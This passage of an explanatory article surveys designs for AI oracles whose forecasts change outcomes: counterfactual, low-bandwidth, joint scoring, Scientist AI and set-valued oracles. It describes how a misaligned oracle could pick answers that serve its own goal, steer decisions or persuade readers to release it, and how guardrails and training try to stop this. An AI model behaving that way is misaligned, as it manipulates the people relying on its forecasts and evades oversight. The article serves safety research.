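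A commenter on Rubi and Johannes's post thought oracles would obviously have this focus by default. Rubi and Johannes replied that this was more likely than not, but that nothing in training pushes towards it and no current method can guarantee it or test for it. Dai had been more optimistic in 2019, arguing that gradient descent on a single question should penalize sacrificing any accuracy for the sake of later questions, and so reduce how far ahead the model looks. Hubinger objected that a simple agent might naturally care about what happens beyond the current episode, especially in the real world, where the boundaries between episodes are blurred. Dai answered that this applied better to agents that take many steps per episode than to an oracle that gives one answer, but neither had an experiment to settle the disagreement.

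### The reward and the learned goal

Another objection is that turning the oracle off doesn't limit its goals to the present. A capable system would predict that a nearly identical one will soon face a similar question. If its goals include that successor's success, it still has a reason to escape. A commenter on *Oracle paper* asked whether Armstrong was assuming that the AI would cooperate. He replied that "we hand the Oracle its utility", so in theory the designers can define that utility to cover only one episode, and can train the oracle in episodes if it needs training.

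This is a good answer for an agent whose designers write its goal into the program. Developers of neural networks instead choose a score, and training adjusts the network until it scores well, which may leave it with a different goal that earned the same scores. One participant in *Contest* therefore wanted arguments about which models training would find, rather than about which behavior would earn the most reward.

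Many goals could produce a record of good forecasts. Rubi and Johannes give the example of an oracle that aims for its forecast to turn out right. During training it never gets a chance to act after it answers, so it looks the same as an oracle that tries to give its best estimate. If it did get the chance, it might try to make its forecast come true. An oracle could also describe the world in which nobody reads its answer, while choosing its words for their effect in the actual world. They compare this to someone who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman and picks the answer that will impress their friends.

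They also give a reason for optimism, which is that training may well favor a model that simply reports its estimate over one that maximizes its expected score. Suppose an event has two self-confirming forecasts, 80% and 30%. The score maximizer would choose 80%, because the outcome is then more predictable, while the other model would not be biased toward either forecast. Both have to estimate the probabilities, but the score maximizer also has to work out which report would score highest. This extra step makes the model more complex and never improves its score in training.

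An untrained oracle might also produce a dangerous message by accident while it is still trying out answers. This seems very unlikely because almost no random text would persuade anyone to release an AI. Erasing every early answer avoids the risk.

Erasure limits what an oracle with the wrong goal can do, because any inaccurate answer could get a bad score, and training would then make similar answers less likely. But at a 1% erasure rate, a single harmful answer has a 99% chance of reaching its readers, which may be enough if the oracle needs to succeed only once.

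Some harmful answers would not lower the oracle's score. If a thousand different essays are equally good predictions of what a researcher would have written, the oracle can choose the one that best serves its own goal. That choice gives it about as much influence as freely choosing the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. A forecast of a bank run in whole percentages normally has only one best answer, so giving a different one to influence events would lower the oracle's expected score.

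## Other designs that take the choice away

An oracle that can choose among a thousand equally good essays can pick one that serves a goal of its own. Armstrong and O'Rorke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, gives it much less to choose from. The designers write a short list of answers, check that each one is safe to read, and let the oracle pick one. People always read the answer, and the oracle gets a reward if the answer proves accurate.

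The list keeps out blackmail, hidden instructions and anything else the designers wouldn't want people to read. But the program scores answers that people have read, so the oracle can still raise its score by influencing what they do. If the list for the bank runs from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, the oracle scores best by announcing 100%. If the designers drop every figure above 30%, it scores best by announcing 0%, which keeps depositors calm, but it could then never warn anyone about a bank in real trouble.

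The design therefore suits questions whose best answer stays the best after people hear it, such as which of the 26 companies will make the most profit. For these questions, it has a practical advantage over the counterfactual oracle because it can learn from every answer.

### Two predictors scored against each other

People often consult a predictor to help them choose between a few options, so they could ask what would happen under each one. This fails with a single predictor, because it can score better by giving a false forecast about one option to push people towards a more predictable one. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) shows that scoring two or more predictors against each other can remove this incentive.

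Hudson's example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. No single forecast for these patients can be accurate, because a forecast of 70% or less leaves them without extra care and at 90% risk, while a higher forecast gets them the care and lowers their risk to 20%. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70%, because it is only 20 points too low, while any higher forecast would be more than 50 points too high. With a forecast of 70%, however, the patients don't get the care that would probably save them.

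Suppose the unit instead asks for two forecasts of the risk, one with extra care and one without. If the predictor honestly reports 20% with the care and 90% without it, the unit gives the care and the predictor's expected quadratic score is 0.68. If it falsely reports that the care would raise the risk to 95%, the unit withholds the care. The predictor's accurate forecast of 90% then has an expected score of 0.82, and nobody tests the false one.

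Hudson's solution is to have two predictors answer both questions, and to pay each one its own score minus its rival's. Let q be the outcome probabilities under the option that the unit chooses, and let p₁ and p₂ be the two predictors' forecasts for that option. Under the quadratic score, the first predictor expects

(|q|² − |p₁ − q|²) − (|q|² − |p₂ − q|²) = |p₂ − q|² − |p₁ − q|².

The predictability term, |q|², cancels. A more predictable outcome would raise both predictors' scores equally, so neither gains from bringing it about. Each can gain only by being closer to the truth than its rival.

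The subtraction also rewards a predictor for correcting the other's false forecast. Suppose both predictors report that care would raise the risk to 95%. The unit withholds care, both have correctly forecast the 90% risk without it, and both score zero. If the second predictor instead reports the true 20% risk with care, and the unit acts on the more favorable forecast, the patients get care. The second predictor's forecast is then exactly right and the first's is 75 percentage points too high, so on average the second gains 1.125 points and the first loses the same amount.

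### What the theorem assumes

Hudson's main theorem extends this argument to any number of actions and outcomes and to two or more predictors. Each predictor receives a strictly proper score minus the average of the others' scores. The decision-maker has consistent preferences and judges each action by the most favorable forecast any predictor gives for it. The theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities and that they are in equilibrium, meaning that none could score better by changing its report while the others kept theirs.

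Under those conditions, the decision-maker always takes the action it would take if it knew the truth, and every predictor reports honestly about that action. The proof starts from the fact that each predictor's expected score in equilibrium is zero, so any situation where a predictor could earn a positive score can't be an equilibrium.

Suppose a predictor makes some action look better than the best action really is, and the decision-maker chooses it because of that exaggerated forecast. Only the most favorable forecast counts, so a rival can forecast that action truthfully without changing the decision, and it then outscores the predictor that exaggerated. If a predictor instead makes the best action look worse than it is, a rival can get that action chosen by forecasting it truthfully, and again scores higher.

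A second theorem covers scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, so that nobody has to specify which outcomes are good. Among these, only zero-sum rules of this form can give the guarantee. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

The guarantee is weaker for actions that the decision-maker rejects. In intensive care, both predictors could report a 60% risk without extra care when the true risk is 90%. The unit would still choose the care, but would think it lowers the risk by 40 points instead of 70. A very large lie is risky for a predictor, since a rival might get the rejected action chosen and profit from the error. To get honest forecasts for rejected actions, the decision-maker can occasionally pick one at random. An earlier scheme required some chance of taking every action, however bad. Hudson's requires this only for actions that the decision-maker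 would accept if it knew the truth, but even that could mean withholding care from some patients.

The options also have to be specific. Someone who asks only which restaurant to visit leaves the choice of dish open, and a predictor could influence that choice by forecasting a disappointing meal. Specific options make the list longer, but a decision-maker can search a million options in about 20 comparisons by repeatedly comparing one half of the list with the other.

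The assumption that every predictor knows the truth is harder to satisfy. Hudson lists predictors with different information as a topic for further theoretical work. The argument also depends on each predictor treating its rival's report as fixed. Two copies of one model might instead reason acausally, like the two newspapers' oracles, and each expect the other to give the same report it does. Each would then expect a score difference of zero whatever it reported, so neither would have a reason to prefer the honest report.

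A newspaper can't list the possible actions of thousands of depositors, so the theorem doesn't apply to the bank run. The subtraction would still change the incentives there. Suppose the newspaper prints the average of two forecasts, and depositors react to the average. If both predictors report 90%, one can switch to 10%, which lowers the printed figure to 50% and the chance of a run to 47.6%. Its error is then 37.6 points and its rival's is 42.4, so it gains by switching. If both report 10%, neither can gain by switching, and this is the only equilibrium.

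That result is good for the depositors only because the unstable fixed point happens to be at 60%. If it were at 40%, with the other two unchanged, the only equilibrium would be for both predictors to forecast the panic. Competition removes the reward for a predictable outcome, but when people react to a single published figure, competition can still favor one self-confirming forecast over another for reasons unrelated to their welfare.

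### Training against a copy

Hudson tested joint scoring in a simulated world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialized neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences was more likely to choose actions whose forecast outcomes it preferred. Other networks learned to predict the outcomes. Their training updates included the effect of each forecast on the decision, so the networks were rewarded for influence, which ordinary supervised learning does not do.

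Without joint scoring, the networks learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions, which made their forecasts for the chosen actions very accurate. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving at about the same time. With joint scoring, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results both kept rising.

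The experiments used two versions of joint scoring. In one, each network competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. The two scores were equal for every action, so the network gained nothing by changing the decision, and each update depended only on accuracy. Hudson notes that these updates are nearly the same as they would be if forecasts had no influence during training. In the other version, the program randomly switched off different parts of one network to produce two slightly different forecasts, and scored them against each other.

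A second experiment began with networks that had already learned to steer. The version with slightly different forecasts reduced the steering faster and further than training that only removed the reward for influence, and this difference was statistically significant. It also did better than the frozen copy, but that difference was not statistically significant. The results changed little when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the Brier score or added more competitors.

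The experiments support the theorem's main mechanism, but they used a tiny world and networks that had no way to collude. Since the frozen copy gives almost the same updates as ordinary supervised learning, it would add little for a developer who already trains that way. Joint scoring matters more when something else selects for high scores, such as a model that searches for high-scoring answers or a market that keeps the most successful forecasters.

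### Putting the influence into the question

Hudson's predictors still compete for a score. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is trying to build a predictor with no preference about what happens. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two main parts. A generator proposes hypotheses and explanations, and an estimator judges how probable they are. Only the estimator has to be neutral, because it can reject misleading arguments from the generator.

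One way to deal with influence is to mention it in the question. According to Heitzig, this overview and a 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues advise asking only counterfactual questions. The simplest such question is how likely an event is if the answer has no effect. For the bank, the correct answer is 20%, the same as the counterfactual oracle's. This wording removes the need to erase answers, but if no answers are erased, there are no outcomes to check the 20% against.

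Fornasiere and colleagues instead ask how likely the event would be "if you were to output q as the answer to this query", and repeat the question for different values of q. For the bank, the correct answer is 15.8% when q is 20%, and 10% when q is 10%. The estimator is therefore describing the reaction function one point at a time, rather than a world where nobody reads the answer. If the newspaper then prints q, the assumption in the question is true.

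Heitzig's complaint that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world therefore applies to the simplest version but not to this one. Another difficulty is that the newspaper will print only one value of q, so nobody will observe what the others would have caused. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to these questions is still an open problem.

### A predictor trained without consequences

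*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* develops LawZero's approach formally. Rewording the question is only one part of the design, and much of the protection comes from how developers train the predictor. They fix the training data before training begins. The predictor then learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from combining some initial beliefs with those data.

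The data also distinguish facts from claims. A predictor trained on ordinary text might learn to imitate the people who wrote it, including their goals. To prevent this, developers would record most text as what a particular source said at a particular time. A flat-earth website then becomes evidence about what its authors say, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether they are right. The paper specifies what this conversion must achieve but doesn't provide a finished method.

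Training must be consequence-invariant, so the effects of published answers can't influence any update or the choice of which version of the predictor to keep. The predictor may still learn to forecast those effects. It could learn that publishing a 100% chance of failure would probably bring down the bank, but no update would reward it for causing or preventing the failure.

The training data for a later predictor can include outcomes observed after deployment. This seems safe if the records include the published forecast, because the new predictor can then learn how depositors react to it. If the records omit the forecast, this is much more like ordinary retraining, which can drift to a self-confirming forecast.

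The paper also gives a mathematical version of consequence invariance, based on symmetry. Suppose a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. If the published forecast for the chance of a move up is between 25% and 75%, it becomes the actual chance. Every forecast in that range is self-confirming, so a predictor could steer the number while remaining perfectly accurate.

Swapping every move up with a move down, and vice versa, turns a possible future into a mirror-image future that was equally likely at the start. A consequence-invariant predictor treats the two futures alike, so if it forecasts a 60% chance of a move up when the number is 3, it must forecast a 40% chance of a move up when the number is −3. It therefore can't push the number towards 5 from everywhere, since that would require forecasts above 50% at both 3 and −3.

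The predictor could still push the number towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries exist, and a calm bank and a failed bank generally aren't mirror images. The paper proves that the Bayesian posterior has the required symmetry. Partly trained predictors may lack it, so the paper assumes only that the training process treats mirror-image predictors alike.

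### Choosing what to publish

The design treats publication as an intervention, meaning that someone sets the published answer from outside. For the bank, the predictor estimates

Q(run | do(publish q)),

where "do" marks the intervention. This has one correct value for each q, so the predictor doesn't need to choose among self-confirming answers. That choice comes later, when a separate program decides what to publish. The program looks for an answer that satisfies

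q = Q(run | do(publish q)),

which is the condition f(p) = p in different notation. It finds 10%, 60% and 90%.

The rule for choosing among them must be explicit and auditable. It may favor the answer with the lowest predicted risk of harm, in which case the newspaper would print 10%. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as choosing the answer that commits the least about the future. If that means the least certain forecast, the newspaper would print the unstable 60%. Ignoring consequences keeps the system from acting on a preference, but it also discards available information about which answer is safer.

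If no self-confirming answer exists, the program can publish the answer that comes closest to confirming itself. In Hudson's intensive care example, that is 70%, the same harmful forecast that a score-maximizing predictor would give. A rule that put the predicted risk of harm first would avoid that forecast, so auditors have to check what the rule does when no self-confirming answer exists.

Another check is a guardrail that blocks any answer that would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with publishing nothing. The program uses the predictor to estimate this increase before publishing the answer. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). In the bank example, publishing nothing gives a 20% chance of a run, or log-odds of −1.39. Publishing 90% raises the log-odds by 3.58, which would exceed any reasonable limit, while publishing 10% lowers them.

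The comparison assumes that publishing no forecast is the cautious option. If the intensive care unit gives no extra care when it has no forecast, the patients' risk is 90% whether the program publishes a forecast of 70% or none at all. The guardrail then detects no increase in harm and allows the forecast.

### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so a predictor that consistently underestimated harm could get dangerous answers past it. The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces such a predictor:

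P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad · R_shell.

A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a limit the designers set. The baseline is a system that never answers.

The paper groups randomly initialized predictors into narrow bands, so that those in a band are about equally far from the training target. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share in a band. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

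The proof is short. Within any band, the dangerous share after training is at most C_bad times its starting value, and the starting value is at most R_shell. Averaging over all the bands gives the same limit. But the theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, and doesn't show that the product of C_bad and R_shell is small. If C_bad were a billion in the example above, the limit would be 100%, which any share satisfies. The paper acknowledges that nobody can calculate either factor directly in practice.

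The paper argues that R_shell is small because serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. Suppose that the predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and that harming 100 users requires it to misjudge 100 replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper presents this only as an illustration, since the theorem doesn't assume independence.

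The assumption that the errors are independent is doubtful. One underlying mistake, such as treating flattery as harmless to vulnerable people, could cause all 10,000 errors. If 1% of predictors made that mistake, the dangerous share could be close to 1%. According to the paper's appendix, which describes a version of this problem, dangerous predictors need not be rare if the harmful errors lie in directions that barely increase training error.

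Some harms can result from a single error. For example, the newspaper could set off a bank run with one false forecast. The paper limits its argument to harms that are unlikely to result from a single mistaken prediction, unless the mistake is very large, and it excludes errors caused by too little data or computing power. The argument is therefore much weaker for the bank run, the main example here, than for a long campaign to escape human control.

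The case for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training has no direct signal that favors dangerous predictors. Training could still favor them by accident if the features that make a predictor accurate also tend to make it dangerous. The paper suggests looking for dangerous predictors among those with similar training error. Such a search could refute the claim that they are rare by finding many, but it couldn't prove the claim.

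The complete safety case also assumes that the ideal Bayesian predictor would be safe behind the guardrail, although many small, acceptable increases in risk could add up. The accuracy argument assumes that, with enough data and computing power, the predictor comes close to that ideal and understands questions as people intend them. The theorem covers only one predictor, so it leaves open what happens when several interact, as with the two newspapers. The paper reports no experiments on any of this.

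Heitzig, who did not co-write the paper, accepts most of the design and describes his own work as complementary. He focuses on the program that chooses among self-confirming answers. He thinks a rule for picking one answer gives the system discretion, which a capable system might learn to exploit. The audited rule could have this weakness if it relied on the predictor's harm estimates, because an error in those estimates could change which answer people see.

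### Answering with a set

Heitzig instead proposes publishing a set of probabilities chosen by a rule fixed in advance. The simplest requirement would be that the set contains the true probability after people have read it. But many sets meet that requirement. In the bank example, the set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% both do. The range from 0% to 100% always does, but readers learn nothing from it.

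He therefore adds a stronger condition. Let C be the published set and f(C) the probability of the event after people read it. Readers may narrow the set down and act on only part of it, which he writes as C′. The answer should remain correct whichever part they use, and it shouldn't include any probability that no part would produce. To express this, he defines the operator

F(C) = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

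F takes a set and returns every probability that could result from acting on some subset of it. An acceptable answer C must satisfy F(C) = C. Because the empty set is a subset of every set, every acceptable answer includes f(∅), the baseline probability if the oracle declines to answer.

Adding probabilities to C can only give readers more to act on, so F keeps all its earlier results when C grows. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that such an operator has a smallest fixed point, a set that satisfies F(C) = C and lies inside every other set that does. The oracle reports that set. The usual proof that a single correct forecast exists requires the reaction function to be continuous, but this theorem doesn't. If the answer has no effect on the event, the smallest set contains only the ordinary forecast.

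For the bank, the calculation starts from the empty set and first adds 20%, the chance of a run if nobody reads the prediction. Publishing 20% would make the chance of a run 15.8%, so 15.8% is added next, followed by 12.9%, 11.3% and so on towards 10%. The full set can be complicated because it also depends on how depositors would react to several figures at once. Heitzig gets a much simpler result by requiring the answer to be an unbroken range.

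His interval theorem has two main conditions. First, the reaction function for single forecasts must be continuous and must never fall as the forecast rises. Second, publishing several figures together must never produce a probability outside the range that those figures would produce one at a time. The answer then runs from the baseline to the self-confirming forecast that repeated correction would reach, which for the bank means from 20% down to 10%. The curve's slight dip below 0.7% doesn't affect this, because the calculation never reaches that range.

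The upper end of the range, 20%, is the chance in a week when nobody reads a forecast, and the lower end, 10%, is self-confirming. Once depositors have read the range, the second condition puts the true chance between 10% and 15.8%. The chance could then be above 15.8% only if readers acted as if the oracle had said nothing. Heitzig's answer includes the counterfactual oracle's 20%, though he objects to using that figure on its own.

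The rule prevents the oracle from choosing between calm and panic, but it doesn't make the answer safe. If the baseline, meaning the chance when no one reads the prediction, were 70%, the range would be 70% to 90%. The answer also changes abruptly around the unstable fixed point. A baseline of 59% gives a range of 10% to 59%, while a baseline of 61% gives 61% to 90%. A two-point error in the baseline could therefore produce almost the opposite message.

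Strong reactions in the other direction can make the range very wide. Suppose the chance of a jam is 80% without a forecast, and drivers react to forecasts so that f(p) = 1 − p. The interval theorem doesn't apply, because a higher forecast makes a jam less likely. If the drivers' reaction to a range is no more extreme than their reactions to the individual figures in it, the smallest suitable range is 20% to 80%. That range reflects the uncertainty accurately, but it would be of little use to a driver.

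### When the set breaks into pieces

Heitzig illustrates the general method with the startup founder, whose chance of success is 40% if the oracle declines to answer. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% are self-confirming. He assumes that the founder finds ambiguity unsettling, so a wide range of forecasts moves her chance of success back towards 40%. If the oracle reported the whole range from 10% to 90%, her chance would be about 41%.

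When he doesn't require an unbroken range, the smallest set covers everything from 10% to about 26%, plus isolated points up to 40%. It includes the self-confirming 10% but not the more hopeful 80% or 90%, because repeated corrections starting at 40% lead downwards. The set has gaps because the founder's reaction to ambiguity violates the second condition of the interval theorem, and a finer calculation doesn't close the gaps.

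Heitzig also considers the smallest suitable set that contains the baseline and every self-confirming forecast. In the founder's case, this is the range from 10% to 90%, which treats the self-confirming forecasts equally but gives her very little guidance. He leaves open which version is better, so designers would have to decide that in advance, along with whether answers must be unbroken ranges. They would make these choices once for all questions, rather than leaving the oracle to choose for each answer.

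To use the method, a developer could train a network to predict what would happen after each possible report, then have a separate program calculate the set. An ordinary proper scoring rule would work for training, as long as no training signal depended on which set the program selected. Heitzig shows how to round the possible answers outwards so that the calculation always finishes. A guardrail could then compare the highest probability in a set of harm estimates with its limit, and publish the answer, withhold it or refer it to a person.

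The main practical problem is learning the reactions, because the newspaper observes an outcome only for the report it prints, while the program needs estimates for every report it considers. Heitzig lists this as an open question. He also asks what can be said in general about the shape of the smallest set, and when the two versions coincide. His evidence is proofs and worked examples. He did not train an oracle or test how people respond to sets of probabilities.

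### The designs side by side

| Design | What it removes | What the answer means | What training needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | The reward for answers that people read | What would happen if nobody read the answer | Erased answers whose outcomes a program can score | A derivation for an ideal reward-maximizer and a small simulation with 26 companies |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | Every answer outside a checked list | The listed answer that scores best after people read it | A safe list and outcomes that a program can score | An argument that covers questions whose best answer survives publication |
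| Joint scoring | The gain from making the outcome more predictable | What would happen under each option, with the firmest guarantee for the option taken | At least two predictors, a list of options and outcomes for those taken | Theorems that assume shared knowledge, and experiments in a toy world |
| Scientist AI predictor | Any training signal from the effects of published answers | What would happen after a given answer, with separate code choosing which one to publish | Fixed data that separate facts from claims, and reliable estimates of reactions | A theorem whose two factors nobody has measured, and no reported experiments |
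| Set-valued oracle | The oracle's choice among self-confirming answers | A set that stays correct whichever part of it readers act on | Estimates of reactions to reports that nobody has published | Existence and interval theorems, and worked numerical examples |
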